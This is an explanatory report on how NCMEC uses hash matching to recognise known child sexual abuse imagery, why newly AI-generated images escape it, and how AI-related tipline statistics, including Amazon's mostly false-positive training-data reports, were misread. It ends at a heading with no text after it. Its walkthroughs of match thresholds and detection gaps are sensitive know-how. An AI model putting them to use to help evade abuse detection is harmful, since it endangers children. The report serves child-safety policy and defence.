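# NCMEC on AI-generated abuse imagery, the limits of hash matching and the strain on victim identification

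## How NCMEC came to rely on fingerprints of known images

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a private, nonprofit organisation that serves as the United States' clearinghouse for cases of missing and sexually exploited children. It receives reports of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images and videos that sexually exploit a child, passes them to police, and helps police identify the children. Most of the files it receives are repeats, and NCMEC handles the volume by using computers to recognise files that a person has already reviewed. Generative AI strains this system because a newly generated image has no earlier copy to match.

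Revé and John Walsh founded NCMEC with other child advocates in 1984, three years after their six-year-old son, Adam, disappeared and was murdered. NCMEC's work on online exploitation began later and relies on two programmes. DeLaune (2023), testifying to the US Senate for NCMEC, traced both to the 1990s, when wider internet access let offenders approach children and share CSAM openly. In 1998 NCMEC opened the CyberTipline, where the public and online platforms (which NCMEC calls "electronic service providers") report suspected child sexual exploitation.

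The Child Victim Identification Program (CVIP) followed in 2002. In *Lost and Exploited*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf, Shehan (2026) said staff kept seeing the same children in report after report and wanted to track which of them police had identified. Police now send CVIP the files they seize from offenders, and NCMEC checks whether the children in them are already known. If they are, it can direct the officer to the agency that handled the case. If not, its analysts search the files for clues to who and where the child is. By March 2026 CVIP had received more than 465 million images and videos, and police had identified more than 36,000 children with its help. The same children still appear repeatedly, and NCMEC has counted images of one girl more than 1.4 million times in offenders' collections.

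### A duty to report, but not to search

A platform that has "actual knowledge" of apparent CSAM on its service must report it to the CyberTipline. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. Federal law does not require platforms to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan for" violations, though many choose to, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* (2022).

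Congress has a constitutional reason to be cautious about imposing a stronger duty. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and courts generally exclude evidence from such searches. The amendment does not bind a private company that scans its own servers by choice. If Congress ordered the scanning, or pressed hard enough for it, a court might treat the company as an agent of the government, and prosecutors could lose their evidence.

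Many platforms scan for files that somebody has reviewed before, and that earlier review has mattered in court. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a platform's software flagged but no employee opened. The Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits have said they don't, partly on the ground that a person must at some point have viewed an identical file. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021, in *United States v. Wilson*, that they do. The CyberTipline form, excerpted in Stanford's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, has a box marked "File Viewed by Company". Under the Ninth Circuit's rule, whether police need a warrant may depend on whether the platform can tick that box.

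### Two kinds of hash

The scanning software compares hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file and that serves as the file's fingerprint. The same program always computes the same hash from the same file, so platforms can compare hashes instead of images, and NCMEC can give them a list of hashes without sharing the abuse images.

A cryptographic hash of a photograph depends on every bit in the file. Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó (2021) note in *Do You See What I See?* that changing the shade of a single pixel produces a different hash, with no resemblance to the old one. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are, for practical purposes, the same. But the method misses many copies that look the same to a viewer, because websites and messaging services often convert or resize pictures, which changes their hashes.

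A perceptual hash is computed from how the picture looks. The UK communications regulator Ofcom gives a simplified example with a five-by-five grid in its paper *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022). The example here follows the same steps with a four-by-four grid and invented numbers. The program first shrinks the bridge photograph and converts it to shades of grey. It lays the grid over the result and measures the average brightness of each square, from 0 for black to 255 for white. Then it averages all sixteen squares, which gives about 135 here, and writes 1 for each square brighter than that and 0 for each darker one.

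| Row of the grid | Brightness of its four squares | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 210, 220, 215, 205 | 1111 |
| Towers against the sky | 200, 90, 195, 80 | 1010 |
| Deck of the bridge | 60, 50, 55, 65 | 0000 |
| Water | 120, 150, 133, 110 | 0100 |

The hash of the photograph is therefore 1111 1010 0000 0100. If someone saves a smaller copy, one square of water might change from 133 to 136, just over the average. That flips one bit and leaves the other fifteen unchanged. The program counts the positions at which two hashes differ, and that count is the distance between them. The match threshold is the largest distance at which the software still treats two pictures as the same.

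| Picture compared with the original | Hash | Distance | Match if threshold is 2? | Match if threshold is 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller copy of the photograph | 1111 1010 0000 0110 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Another bridge, from a similar angle | 1111 1000 0000 0001 | 3 | No | Yes |
| The same bridge, from the far bank | 1100 1001 0011 0100 | 6 | No | No |
| A harbour | 0011 0110 1001 1100 | 7 | No | No |

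At a threshold of 2, the software gets all four right. At 0 it would miss the smaller copy, and at 3 it would wrongly accept the other bridge. The operator has to trade missed copies against false alarms, and Ofcom notes that the right balance depends on the use.

The third row of the table shows the same bridge, yet the hashes are far apart because the method compares whole pictures and does not identify the objects in them. Ofcom gives the example of hamburgers, where two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. For the same reason, a new photograph of a child whom NCMEC already knows will not usually match older photographs of that child.

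Working systems use longer hashes and better measurements. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ, an algorithm that Facebook had just released, on files from Australian police investigations. PDQ produces a 256-bit hash from wave patterns in the image rather than from plain brightness. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about 128 of those bits, as two series of coin tosses would, and PDQ's developers recommended counting two images as a confident match if they differ in 30 bits or fewer. A threshold so far below 128 allows for ordinary changes to a copy while producing few false matches. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which Shenkman and colleagues described in 2021 as the most widespread perceptual method for finding CSAM, also compares images by likeness.

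### One file's path through NCMEC

A platform may discover an abuse image that nobody has reviewed before through a complaint or a classifier, a machine-learning model that estimates what an image shows without needing an earlier copy. The platform sends the image to the CyberTipline, ideally with details of the user and a possible location. NCMEC tries to establish where the user is and makes the report available to the police force best placed to act. That force is usually abroad, since 77% of the reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States.

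An analyst at NCMEC views the image and labels it with the type of content, the estimated age range of the child and other details that help police decide which reports to open first. From then on, NCMEC's systems recognise the image when a platform reports it again. Analysts must review a file at least three times and confirm that it is CSAM before NCMEC adds its hash to the list it shares with platforms. Platforms that have chosen to use the list can then find copies on their services, remove them and report them to the CyberTipline, where NCMEC can already recognise them.

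The three reviews guard against wrong entries, any one of which could lead every platform using the list to flag the same innocent picture. In 2023, NCMEC commissioned Concentrix, a company that moderates content for large firms, to check the list (Concentrix, 2024). Nine moderators went through all 538,922 unique images and videos then on it, and each file had two independent reviews. They agreed that 99.99% of the files met the federal definition. Of the 59 exceptions, 50 fell outside that definition, and the rest included damaged videos and files in which the moderators could not tell a child from an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days. The check is good evidence that the list contains very few mistakes, but it did not measure how much CSAM the list misses or how often a platform's perceptual matching pairs the wrong pictures.

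The scale of the operation appears in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports that year, more than a million of them from Amazon's scanning of AI training data. Reports from platforms contained 61.8 million files: 29.4 million images, 26.3 million videos and 6.1 million files of other kinds. NCMEC labelled more than 14.6 million files during the year, which brought its running total to 77.1 million. At the end of December it was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 platforms. (That number counts hashes, where Concentrix counted images and videos, so the two make a poor measure of the list's growth.)

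How much of the internet the hash list covers depends far more on whether the largest services use it than on the number of companies signed up, which is 78. Of the more than 2,000 platforms registered to report, only just over 300 sent any report in 2025, and five of those accounted for more than three quarters of the total.

### What the matching saves

According to NCMEC, 13.9 million of the 29.4 million reported images and 7.3 million of the 26.3 million reported videos were unique. The other 34.5 million files, about 62% of the 55.7 million total, were repeats.

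"Unique" here means distinct, so a unique file may be one that NCMEC had already seen. An image that analysts labelled ten years ago and platforms reported 5,000 times in 2025 adds one to the count of unique files and 4,999 to the repeats. Some of the 21.2 million unique files were therefore already familiar, and the system could probably recognise more than 62% of the files. The labour saved is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many of the repeats analysts would have opened without the software. The count also depends on how the software compares files. If it treats only exact copies as repeats, a resized copy counts as another unique file.

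Similarly, Google estimates that about 90% of the imagery it reports is already known, according to NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*. That figure describes what Google detects and may be a poor measure of what people upload, because a platform that searches mainly with hashes will mainly find files that have hashes.

Hash matching also reduces how often reviewers have to view the same image. Dalins and colleagues note that each time software fails to recognise a copy, somebody has to look at it again, and they conservatively estimate that this happens hundreds of thousands of times a year in Australian law enforcement alone. In a survey by Bourke and Craun, cited by Ramachandran (2026) in *CaseLinker*, about a quarter of more than 600 people working on internet crimes against children reported high to severe symptoms of secondary traumatic stress, the distress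 that comes from exposure to other people's trauma. Hash matching cannot remove that burden, because someone still has to examine whatever the software does not recognise.

The other purpose of matching is speed. An image that has circulated for twenty years still harms the person in it, but the abuse it records may have ended long ago. An image that matches nothing could come from a child who is in danger today. NCMEC sorts reports by urgency, which it calls triage. In 2025 it escalated more than 53,000 reports, roughly one in 400, to police as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. These reports are hard to pick out. Pfefferkorn's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a summary of research based on 66 interviews, describes how two reports can look nearly identical to a police officer when only one would lead to a child who is being abused.

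NCMEC therefore describes its automated matching as a way to focus staff on newer imagery. That focus can help investigators identify a child quickly, as in a February 2026 case that Shehan described to the Senate. The images in a CyberTipline report appeared to NCMEC's analysts to be newly produced, and data embedded in the files led them to a possible address in Louisiana. State investigators identified the child, an infant, and arrested the offender within five hours of receiving the referral.

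## 2023 to 2024: why newly generated images escape hash matching

The images in the Louisiana case appeared to be new, and hash matching cannot find new images because nobody has yet reviewed them and added their hashes to a list. A new image's perceptual hash might be close to that of an unrelated listed picture, but only by accident.

This is as true of a photograph taken this morning as of an image generated this morning. Generative AI changes how many new images one person can produce. NCMEC's blog post *Generative AI CSAM is CSAM* (2024) warned that users of some AI services could make such images "at will". In written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes*, Shehan (2024) described boys who had used AI to make sexualised images of their classmates, often hundreds at a time. By October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a UK-based charity that finds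 CSAM and works to remove it, had counted more than 20,000 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts judged about 3,000 of them criminal under UK law, according to NCMEC's policy paper *Briefly: Generative AI CSAM*.

A platform that relies on hash matching alone will not detect a generated image when it first appears. The image is discovered only if a user reports it, a moderator happens to see it or police seize a copy. Until then, nobody reviews it or adds its hash to the list.

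Once platforms report such images, the workload of NCMEC's analysts grows. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that platforms report every file, that the software detects every later copy, and that the generated images differ enough that none matches another.

| What people share | Files reported | Files an analyst must label | Files the software can recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
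| One photograph, 10,000 times | 10,000 | 1 | 9,999 |
| 10,000 different generated images, once each | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 different generated images, ten times each | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |

Adding hashes to the list that NCMEC shares with platforms takes even more work, because each image needs at least three reviews. The 10,000 generated images would need at least 30,000 reviews, compared with at least three for the single photograph. NCMEC labelled about 14.6 million files in 2025. If 1,460 people each generated 10,000 different images and all the images reached the CyberTipline, labelling them would take a year at that rate. Many would not reach it, because platforms can't report images that stay on their makers' computers.

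Once an analyst has labelled a generated image, hash-matching software can recognise copies of it, because a hash depends on the file and not on how someone made the image. The burden on analysts therefore depends on whether generated images circulate widely or mostly turn up once. NCMEC's report for 2025 does not give figures on this.

### What the new image has in common with an old one

A fully synthetic image depicts no particular real child, and there is no earlier copy whose hash could already be on a list. Even if the model was trained on CSAM that is on the list, its output is a new picture with its own hash, so hash matching can't reveal what the model was trained on. In 2023, Stanford researchers found CSAM in a public dataset used to train some image generators. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of the harms, includes such training among the ways synthetic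 images can still victimise real children.

Partly synthetic images are made from pictures of real children, often innocent ones such as photographs from a child's social media account. These photographs would not be on a list of CSAM, so neither the original nor the altered version will match anything.

NCMEC runs a separate service, Take It Down, for cases where the child in a picture may find out about it before any platform does. The service computes a hash from a nude or sexually explicit picture of someone under 18, and NCMEC passes the hash to participating platforms, which can then look for copies. It accepts AI-generated pictures as well as real ones, according to NCMEC's page *Generative AI (GAI)*, and covers nude pictures that may fall short of the legal definition of CSAM. In 2025 people used it to seek the removal of more than 273,000 images and videos, a total that does not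 separate real pictures from generated ones. Take It Down can add a new image's hash to a list before any platform finds the image, but only if the child, or someone helping, knows that the image exists.

Hash matching is most likely to detect an altered image when the original is known CSAM. The altered copy's perceptual hash may still fall within the match threshold, depending on how much of the picture has changed.

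In January 2024, NCMEC's Child Victim Identification Program examined files that police had seized from an offender. Shehan told the subcommittee that NCMEC found they were known images of several victims whom police had identified and recovered in 2007 and 2018. Someone had used AI to add the faces of other children, whom NCMEC did not know.

The case is good evidence that NCMEC can recognise altered images, but weaker evidence about hash matching. Shehan did not say whether software or an analyst made the connection, and the files came from police, so the case did not test any platform's scanning. Even with a hash match, investigators would have found only the record of children recovered years earlier. They would have learned nothing about the added faces, including whether they belonged to real children.

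Hash matching can also catch a known image when somebody uploads it to an AI service to make a new one from it. The upload is a copy of a listed file, so the service can detect it before the new image exists. NCMEC had received reports of such attempts by March 2024. At that point, however, only five AI platforms had both registered with the CyberTipline and submitted reports, and a service cannot check what people do with models they run on their own computers.

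### Could hash matching collapse?

Jacques Marcoux of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that works with NCMEC, warned in a 2024 *Guardian* article that AI could cause the system of hash matching to collapse.

NCMEC has been more guarded. Shehan told the hearing in March 2024 that generative AI was "already challenging how we detect, prevent, and remove" CSAM, according to the transcript, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). He was worried about the growing volume of material, unclear laws and the difficulty of telling real children from synthetic ones. He did not mention hash matching at the hearing or in his written testimony. A year later, two more NCMEC executives, DeLaune in *Ending the Scourge* (2025) and Souras in *The World Wild Web* (2025), both told Congress that offenders' use of AI was "challenging existing protocols",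 but neither mentioned hashing when discussing AI.

NCMEC's paper on minimum safety measures for platforms is the closest it comes to arguing that newly generated images escape hash matching. NCMEC says there that when hashing misses an image, it is usually because nobody has yet detected the image, confirmed it and added it to a database. This applies to all new CSAM, however it is made. The argument about AI is an inference from how hash lists work, and NCMEC has not presented it as a measured effect.

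Hash matching does not appear to have collapsed, based on the available numbers. About 62% of the images and videos that platforms reported in 2025 were repeats, some three years after AI image generators became widely available. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC's staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Even if all of them had arrived in 2025, they would have made up only about 1% of the files that NCMEC labelled that year. Hash lists are also still growing. The Internet Watch Foundation added 317,101 new images and videos to its own list in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

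But these figures count only what platforms found, which is a serious weakness. If platforms that rely on hashes were missing large numbers of generated images, the share of repeats among reported files might hardly change. The 158,000 also excludes any generated image that an analyst mistook for a photograph.

NCMEC mainly blamed encryption for a much larger loss of reports in 2024, when platforms reported about 7 million fewer incidents than in 2023, a fall from 36.2 million to 29.2 million. Souras named end-to-end encryption on Facebook Messenger as the most probable cause, since Facebook's reports alone fell by about 6.9 million. Only the sender and the recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so the platform can no longer check the pictures passing through its servers for matches, whether the images are old or new.

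Hash matching can still recognise copies of old images, however many new ones people generate with AI, and victims whose images have circulated for decades still need it to. But AI could reduce the share of all CSAM that hash matching can find. The loss could be large, though not a collapse, and the reports that platforms send are a poor way to measure it.

### Looking for abuse instead of copies

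The main tool for detecting new images is the classifier, which doesn't need an earlier copy of the image. Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, and it learns patterns it can look for in new pictures. It scores how likely each picture is to be CSAM, and the platform sets the score at which it acts.

NCMEC calls classifiers "uniquely capable" of detecting CSAM that is newly produced or not widely circulated, and it wants services that store, transmit or create images, including generative AI services, to use hashing, classifiers or both. Some services already do. Brooks (2026), writing for Google in *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM*, reported that the company has developed a classifier, which it also offers to partner organisations, and that a Wyoming task force investigating internet crimes against children uses it to sort incoming evidence.

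A classifier makes different mistakes from a hash list because its score is an estimate about a picture that perhaps nobody has reviewed, while a hash match relies on an earlier human review. Because new abuse images are rare among uploaded pictures, even a low error rate can produce many false alarms.

In a hypothetical example, users upload a million pictures, 100 of which are new abuse images. A classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other pictures, or about 1,000. Roughly one in twelve of the 1,090 flagged pictures that a moderator must review is CSAM. If the classifier wrongly flagged only one in ten thousand, there would be about 100 false alarms, and nearly half of the flagged pictures would be CSAM. The platform can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before flagging a picture, but it will then miss more abuse images.

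Someone therefore has to look at what the classifier flags, and NCMEC acknowledges in its paper that no tool is perfect and that human review remains important. Review also matters in court, because the argument that police need no warrant when a person has already viewed an identical file does not obviously extend to a new image that only a classifier has examined. If an employee of the platform opens the image before reporting it, this difficulty largely disappears, but automation then saves the platform less labour.

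Companies' published data make it hard to tell how well classifiers perform on new images. NCMEC notes that platforms do not usually disclose how many files each type of technology found. According to Brooks, automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content that Google reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. That figure combines hash matching with machine learning, and Brooks did not give each one's share. If most of the files were copies of known images, as Google's earlier estimate of about 90% suggests, hash matching could account for most of the detections.

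Splitting the figure would not be enough, because the figure leaves out whatever Google failed to find. Suppose a company reports 10,000 files, of which its software found 9,957 and people found 43. Its score is 99.57% whether the software missed ten other files or ten thousand. Meta has said that it found between 90% and 99% of the child exploitation content it acted on before any user reported it, but this figure also leaves out content that nobody found.

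To measure how many new images a classifier misses, a company would have to run it on images that people had already labelled and that were not in its training data. It would also have to test generated images separately from photographs, since a classifier that does well on one might do worse on the other. Neither Brooks nor NCMEC's paper reports such a test.

Google announced in August 2026 that it was also using classifiers to estimate whether the CSAM it reports is wholly or partly AI-generated. In thirty days, the classifiers tagged roughly 50,000 files, about 6% of those they analysed. Google gave no error rate for the tags and does not treat them as a final determination. It tags only files it is already reporting to NCMEC, so the 6% does not show how many generated images it never detected.

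## 2025 to 2026: what the surge in AI-related reports consisted of

In March 2024, NCMEC told a House subcommittee that its CyberTipline had received 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, counting any report with a link to generative AI, whether or not it contained a generated image. These were a tiny share of the 36 million reports of all kinds, but NCMEC expected the number to grow. Stanford researchers published a study of the tipline that spring. One of them, Shelby Grossman, said that highly realistic AI content would almost certainly flood it in the years to come and make it harder for police to find real children who need rescuing, according to a news summary from the National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA).

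AI-related reports then surged, and in 2025 there were more than a million that year. Most of them turned out not to concern abuse images of any kind, AI-generated or otherwise.

NCMEC counted 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024, only 6,835 of them in the first half of the year. In July 2025 the *New York Times*, in an article that also ran as The Star's *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet*, put the total for the first half of 2025 at 485,000. Two months later, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a "wake-up call"* (2025) gave 440,419 for the same six months, without explaining the difference. The newspaper had attributed 380,000 reports to Amazon and 75,000 to OpenAI, which together exceed NCMEC's later total. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) put the total for all of 2025 at more than 1.5 million.

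The *Times* described the 485,000 as reports of AI-generated CSAM. The next day it ran a correction, quoted in Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, saying the reports also included attempts to create such material. Most of the reports came from training data, which the correction did not mention. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, noted that even the press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating.

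### Amazon's million reports

Most of the AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025 came from Amazon, which had been checking the data it gathered to train its AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (29 January 2026). The Star also published the full article as *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material*. Software compared the files with hashes of known CSAM, and Amazon removed any matches and reported them to NCMEC. An Amazon spokesperson said that none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, and that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything, which produced a high percentage of false positives.

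Amazon had already disclosed part of this in its transparency report for 2024, where it said that it scanned training datasets for known CSAM and reported what it found to NCMEC. When the *Times* asked for comment in July 2025, Amazon pointed to its online reports. Yet Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC about AI-related reports, wondered for six months what Amazon's 380,000 reports were and found out only from Bloomberg.

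NCMEC could not act on the reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon had supplied almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the files nor their hashes. Analysts therefore had no images to label, and police had no suspect or location. Grossman had predicted a different problem, in which realistic images would overwhelm analysts.

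The law does not require a platform to send such details, and Amazon gave two accounts of why it had not. It told Bloomberg that it did not have the information that would make a report useful because of how it sourced the data. But the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* says an Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company's "systems were intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user. In a letter dated 22 April to the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, Amazon (2026) said it had since identified web addresses, where available, for the material it had confirmed as CSAM, so some of the missing information could evidently be recovered.

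Amazon also helps fund NCMEC and holds a seat on its board. In its transparency report for 2025, Amazon said it provides millions of dollars in cloud-computing credits, and that its support that year helped NCMEC improve the CyberTipline's triage and report processing. NCMEC therefore depends partly on a company whose reports it has to judge. McNulty still criticised Amazon by name in January 2026, but NCMEC had not mentioned the company in its September 2025 post, in which it called the rise in AI-related reports and other online crimes "alarming".

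### How a loose threshold produces a million false matches

People at Amazon reviewed the 1,098,047 items that the software had flagged and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, or about one in 250. The other 99.6% were false positives, and Amazon had retracted those 1,093,671 reports by the date of its April letter. Almost all of Amazon's reports were therefore neither AI-generated CSAM, as the public had first believed, nor known images of real victims, as the public came to believe after Bloomberg's article.

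Amazon said it had scanned "billions" of items. At that scale, a slightly looser match threshold can produce far more false matches. Suppose a company compares 5 billion pictures with a list of 10 million hashes, which makes 50 quadrillion comparisons. Suppose the hashes have 256 bits, like PDQ's, and that for unrelated pictures each bit is as likely to match as to differ, independently of the others.

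The chance that two such hashes differ in 30 places or fewer is the number of ways to choose up to 30 positions out of 256, divided by 2^256. The same formula works for other thresholds. Multiplying this chance by the number of comparisons gives the expected number of false matches.

| Match threshold | Chance that two unrelated pictures match | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10^38 | Effectively none |
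| 68 | 1 in 58 trillion | About 860 |
| 72 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | About 44,000 |
| 76 | 1 in 30 billion | About 1.7 million |

Raising the threshold from 68 to 76 multiplies the false matches by about 2,000. Many real pictures share a plain background or a common layout, which makes them less random than coin tosses, so false matches would begin at lower thresholds than the table suggests. Amazon's transparency report gives neither the company's threshold nor its hashing method, and the table does not estimate either.

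As in the classifier example, genuine matches were very rare. If Amazon scanned 5 billion items, its software wrongly flagged only about one in 4,600 of them, but fewer than one in a million was confirmed CSAM.

A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning a training dataset, because a developer loses very little by throwing away a million innocent pictures out of billions, and keeping an abuse image is much worse. But when matches are reported, each false match becomes a tip about a possible crime. Amazon used the same automated match to decide both what to delete and what to report.

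Amazon has since separated the two decisions. People now confirm matches from the public web before Amazon reports them, and the reports include the file and its source address, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*. The committee credits Grassley's inquiry, which opened in April 2026, and NCMEC thanked him for it in August. But NCMEC's report on 2025 dated significant improvements at Amazon to the "early months" of 2026, so Bloomberg's article may deserve some of the credit.

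### The 400,000 reports that did not come from Amazon

Not counting Amazon's 1.1 million, NCMEC received about 400,000 AI-related reports in 2025. In its March 2026 post, NCMEC sorted them by what the user or company had done. Every number in the table is a minimum.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in AI training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
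| Users trying to generate CSAM by uploading a file and writing prompts | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to CSAM files, with no text prompts in the report | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation involving AI, such as grooming through chat | 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell what it was | 133,000, later 200,000 |

NCMEC has published both numbers in the last row, but only the larger one fits the total. The other five rows add up to 197,000. Adding 133,000 gives 330,000, about 70,000 short of the total, while adding 200,000 gives almost 400,000. The smaller number appeared in the March post, in NCMEC's letter to Grassley that month and in one version of NCMEC's web page on generative AI. An apparently newer version of the page lists a total of "more than 400,000" for 2025, with more than 200,000 unclear, and doesn't mention Amazon. It includes no correction notice or reason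 for the change. If the larger number is right, NCMEC cannot tell what part AI played in about half of the reports.

NCMEC's annual report said more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. That figure is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000, so four fifths of it depends on what the 145,000 reports describe. NCMEC's March post says the users in those reports used AI to "alter or manipulate" CSAM files, which would normally produce a new image. Its web page says "engage or alter", which is broader and might include someone who uploaded an existing file to an AI service and got nothing back. That person would have possessed CSAM, but not AI-generated CSAM, and without the prompts it is hard to know what they wanted the service to do.

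Only 7,000 of the 400,000 reports, less than 2%, clearly concern AI-generated CSAM that somebody had made or kept. The true number is probably higher, since some of the altered files and some of the unclear reports must have involved generated images too. The number of reports also doesn't show how many images there were, because one report can contain many files or none.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with what NCMEC had said in January. McNulty told Bloomberg that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports in 2025 had come in "really, really small volumes". Pfefferkorn relied partly on that remark in concluding that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM. McNulty may have meant only reports about training data, since Bloomberg also wrote that other large technology companies had made "a handful" of those. Yet NCMEC later counted 12,000 training-data reports from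 companies other than Amazon, and OpenAI alone had reportedly sent 75,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. Pfefferkorn was right that the Amazon reports did not show a surge in generated images, but it is unclear whether the other 400,000 reports reflect a smaller one.

Excluding Amazon may make the growth look steeper. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services, the account Amazon uses for its training-data reports, filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If NCMEC counted all of them as AI-related, other sources sent about 36,000 that year, and their reports grew roughly elevenfold in 2025, compared with a sixfold rise from the uncorrected totals of 67,000 and 400,000.

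Growth in reports is still a poor guide to growth in offending. By July 2025 about 35 companies were reporting AI-generated images to NCMEC, according to The Star's version of the *Times* article, and some looked for them much harder than others. A single company can change the total when it starts scanning, as Amazon did. NCMEC's breakdown does not divide the categories by company, so it does not show how much of the 145,000 or the 200,000 came from one or two AI services. X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, filed more than 135,000 reports of all kinds in 2025. More than 90% of them were at first useless to police because they contained so little information about the user, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, though X.AI later resubmitted them with more detail.

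### One checkbox for every use of AI

Much of the confusion began with the CyberTipline form, which has a single box labelled "Generative AI". According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking it means the file is believed to contain AI-generated content, but companies have used it much more loosely. In her letter to NCMEC, sent on the day of Bloomberg's article, Pfefferkorn wrote that a company might tick it for an old photograph found in training data, a newly generated image, a text prompt with no image or an attempt to upload known CSAM. Unless the company adds an explanation, all of these look the same. NCMEC had known about the problem since at least February 2025, when she and a colleague interviewed its staff. She asked NCMEC to correct the public misunderstanding and to let companies state exactly what part AI had played.

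NCMEC replied within a day. It said it was in the early stages of a multi-year project to modernise its reporting systems, which would allow clearer and more detailed reports. But it said that platforms decide almost entirely what to send, and that no form can make up for details a company leaves out. It wrote of Amazon, "They choose not to give detail." It also said it had learned about the false positives only the week before.

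The reply fairly answers part of the criticism, because a better form would not have produced the missing files or revealed to NCMEC that the matches were wrong. But the form could have required Amazon to choose between "found in training data" and "generated by a user", which an automated system can do once and apply to every report. NCMEC could then have separated most of the 380,000 reports before anyone published the total. Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations and asked why Amazon had told journalists what it had apparently not told NCMEC.

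As late as June 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC to define what it means for a report to have a generative AI "nexus", NCMEC's term for any link to the technology. Companies are also changing what they send. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, X.AI now includes the prompts used to generate images where applicable, which should leave fewer reports without them. This change and Amazon's human review will make the 2026 totals hard to compare with those for 2025, even if offenders' behavior stays the same.

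The old misunderstanding reappeared in a milder form in November 2026, when Childlight, a child safety institute at the University of Edinburgh, published its yearly index. The web page for the *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) cites an 8,411% rise in "reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". That percentage is too precise, because it is calculated from two rounded numbers, 4,700 and 400,000. Both are also totals of AI-related reports to one American tipline, and many of those reports contain no generated image.

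Childlight is more careful in the index itself, where it warns that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge in AI-generated CSAM, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026). Its researchers also said that changes in detection and reporting may explain part of the increase, according to Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026).

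Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children and material that combines real and synthetic elements. These categories would help police, who need to know whether an image shows a real child. They would not have prevented the confusion over Amazon, because they describe how someone made an image, while Amazon's reports concerned where the company had found it. The CyberTipline form would need to record both.

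## 2024 to 2026: the work of telling real children from synthetic ones

When NCMEC's analysts receive an abuse image of a child they don't recognise, they try to identify and locate the child. In March 2024, John Shehan told a House subcommittee that, because of generative AI, NCMEC and police now "first must determine" whether the image shows a real child who needs rescue or a computer-generated one. He didn't estimate how long this took.

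### How a logo can lead to a child

Analysts in CVIP, NCMEC's victim identification programme, look for details that connect a picture to a place or a person. The file's metadata may help, because phones and cameras often record when and where a photograph was taken. Otherwise, analysts study clothing, objects and surroundings, and search public websites for matches.

In September 2025, NCMEC staff were examining images of a boy who appeared to have been enticed online. They noticed a logo on a sports uniform, traced it to a middle school in Oklahoma and found a possible name, according to Staca Shehan's Senate testimony. NCMEC referred the case to the Oklahoma State Bureau of Investigation, and within hours local police had identified the boy and made sure he was safe.

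The logo was useful because it belonged to a real school. An image generator can put an equally convincing logo on the uniform of a school that doesn't exist. An analyst who searches for that logo and finds nothing can't tell whether the school is imaginary or just hard to find, and has no clear point to stop looking.

Generated files sometimes include metadata naming the software that made them, but this is often missing, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026). Real photographs can lose their metadata too, so its absence doesn't show whether an image is real or synthetic.

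Altered pictures can be even more confusing, because different parts may lead to different children. The files from January 2024, for example, combined known victims with unknown faces. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* warns that mixing real and synthetic material can hide an image's origin and make victims harder to identify.

### Two mistakes with unequal costs

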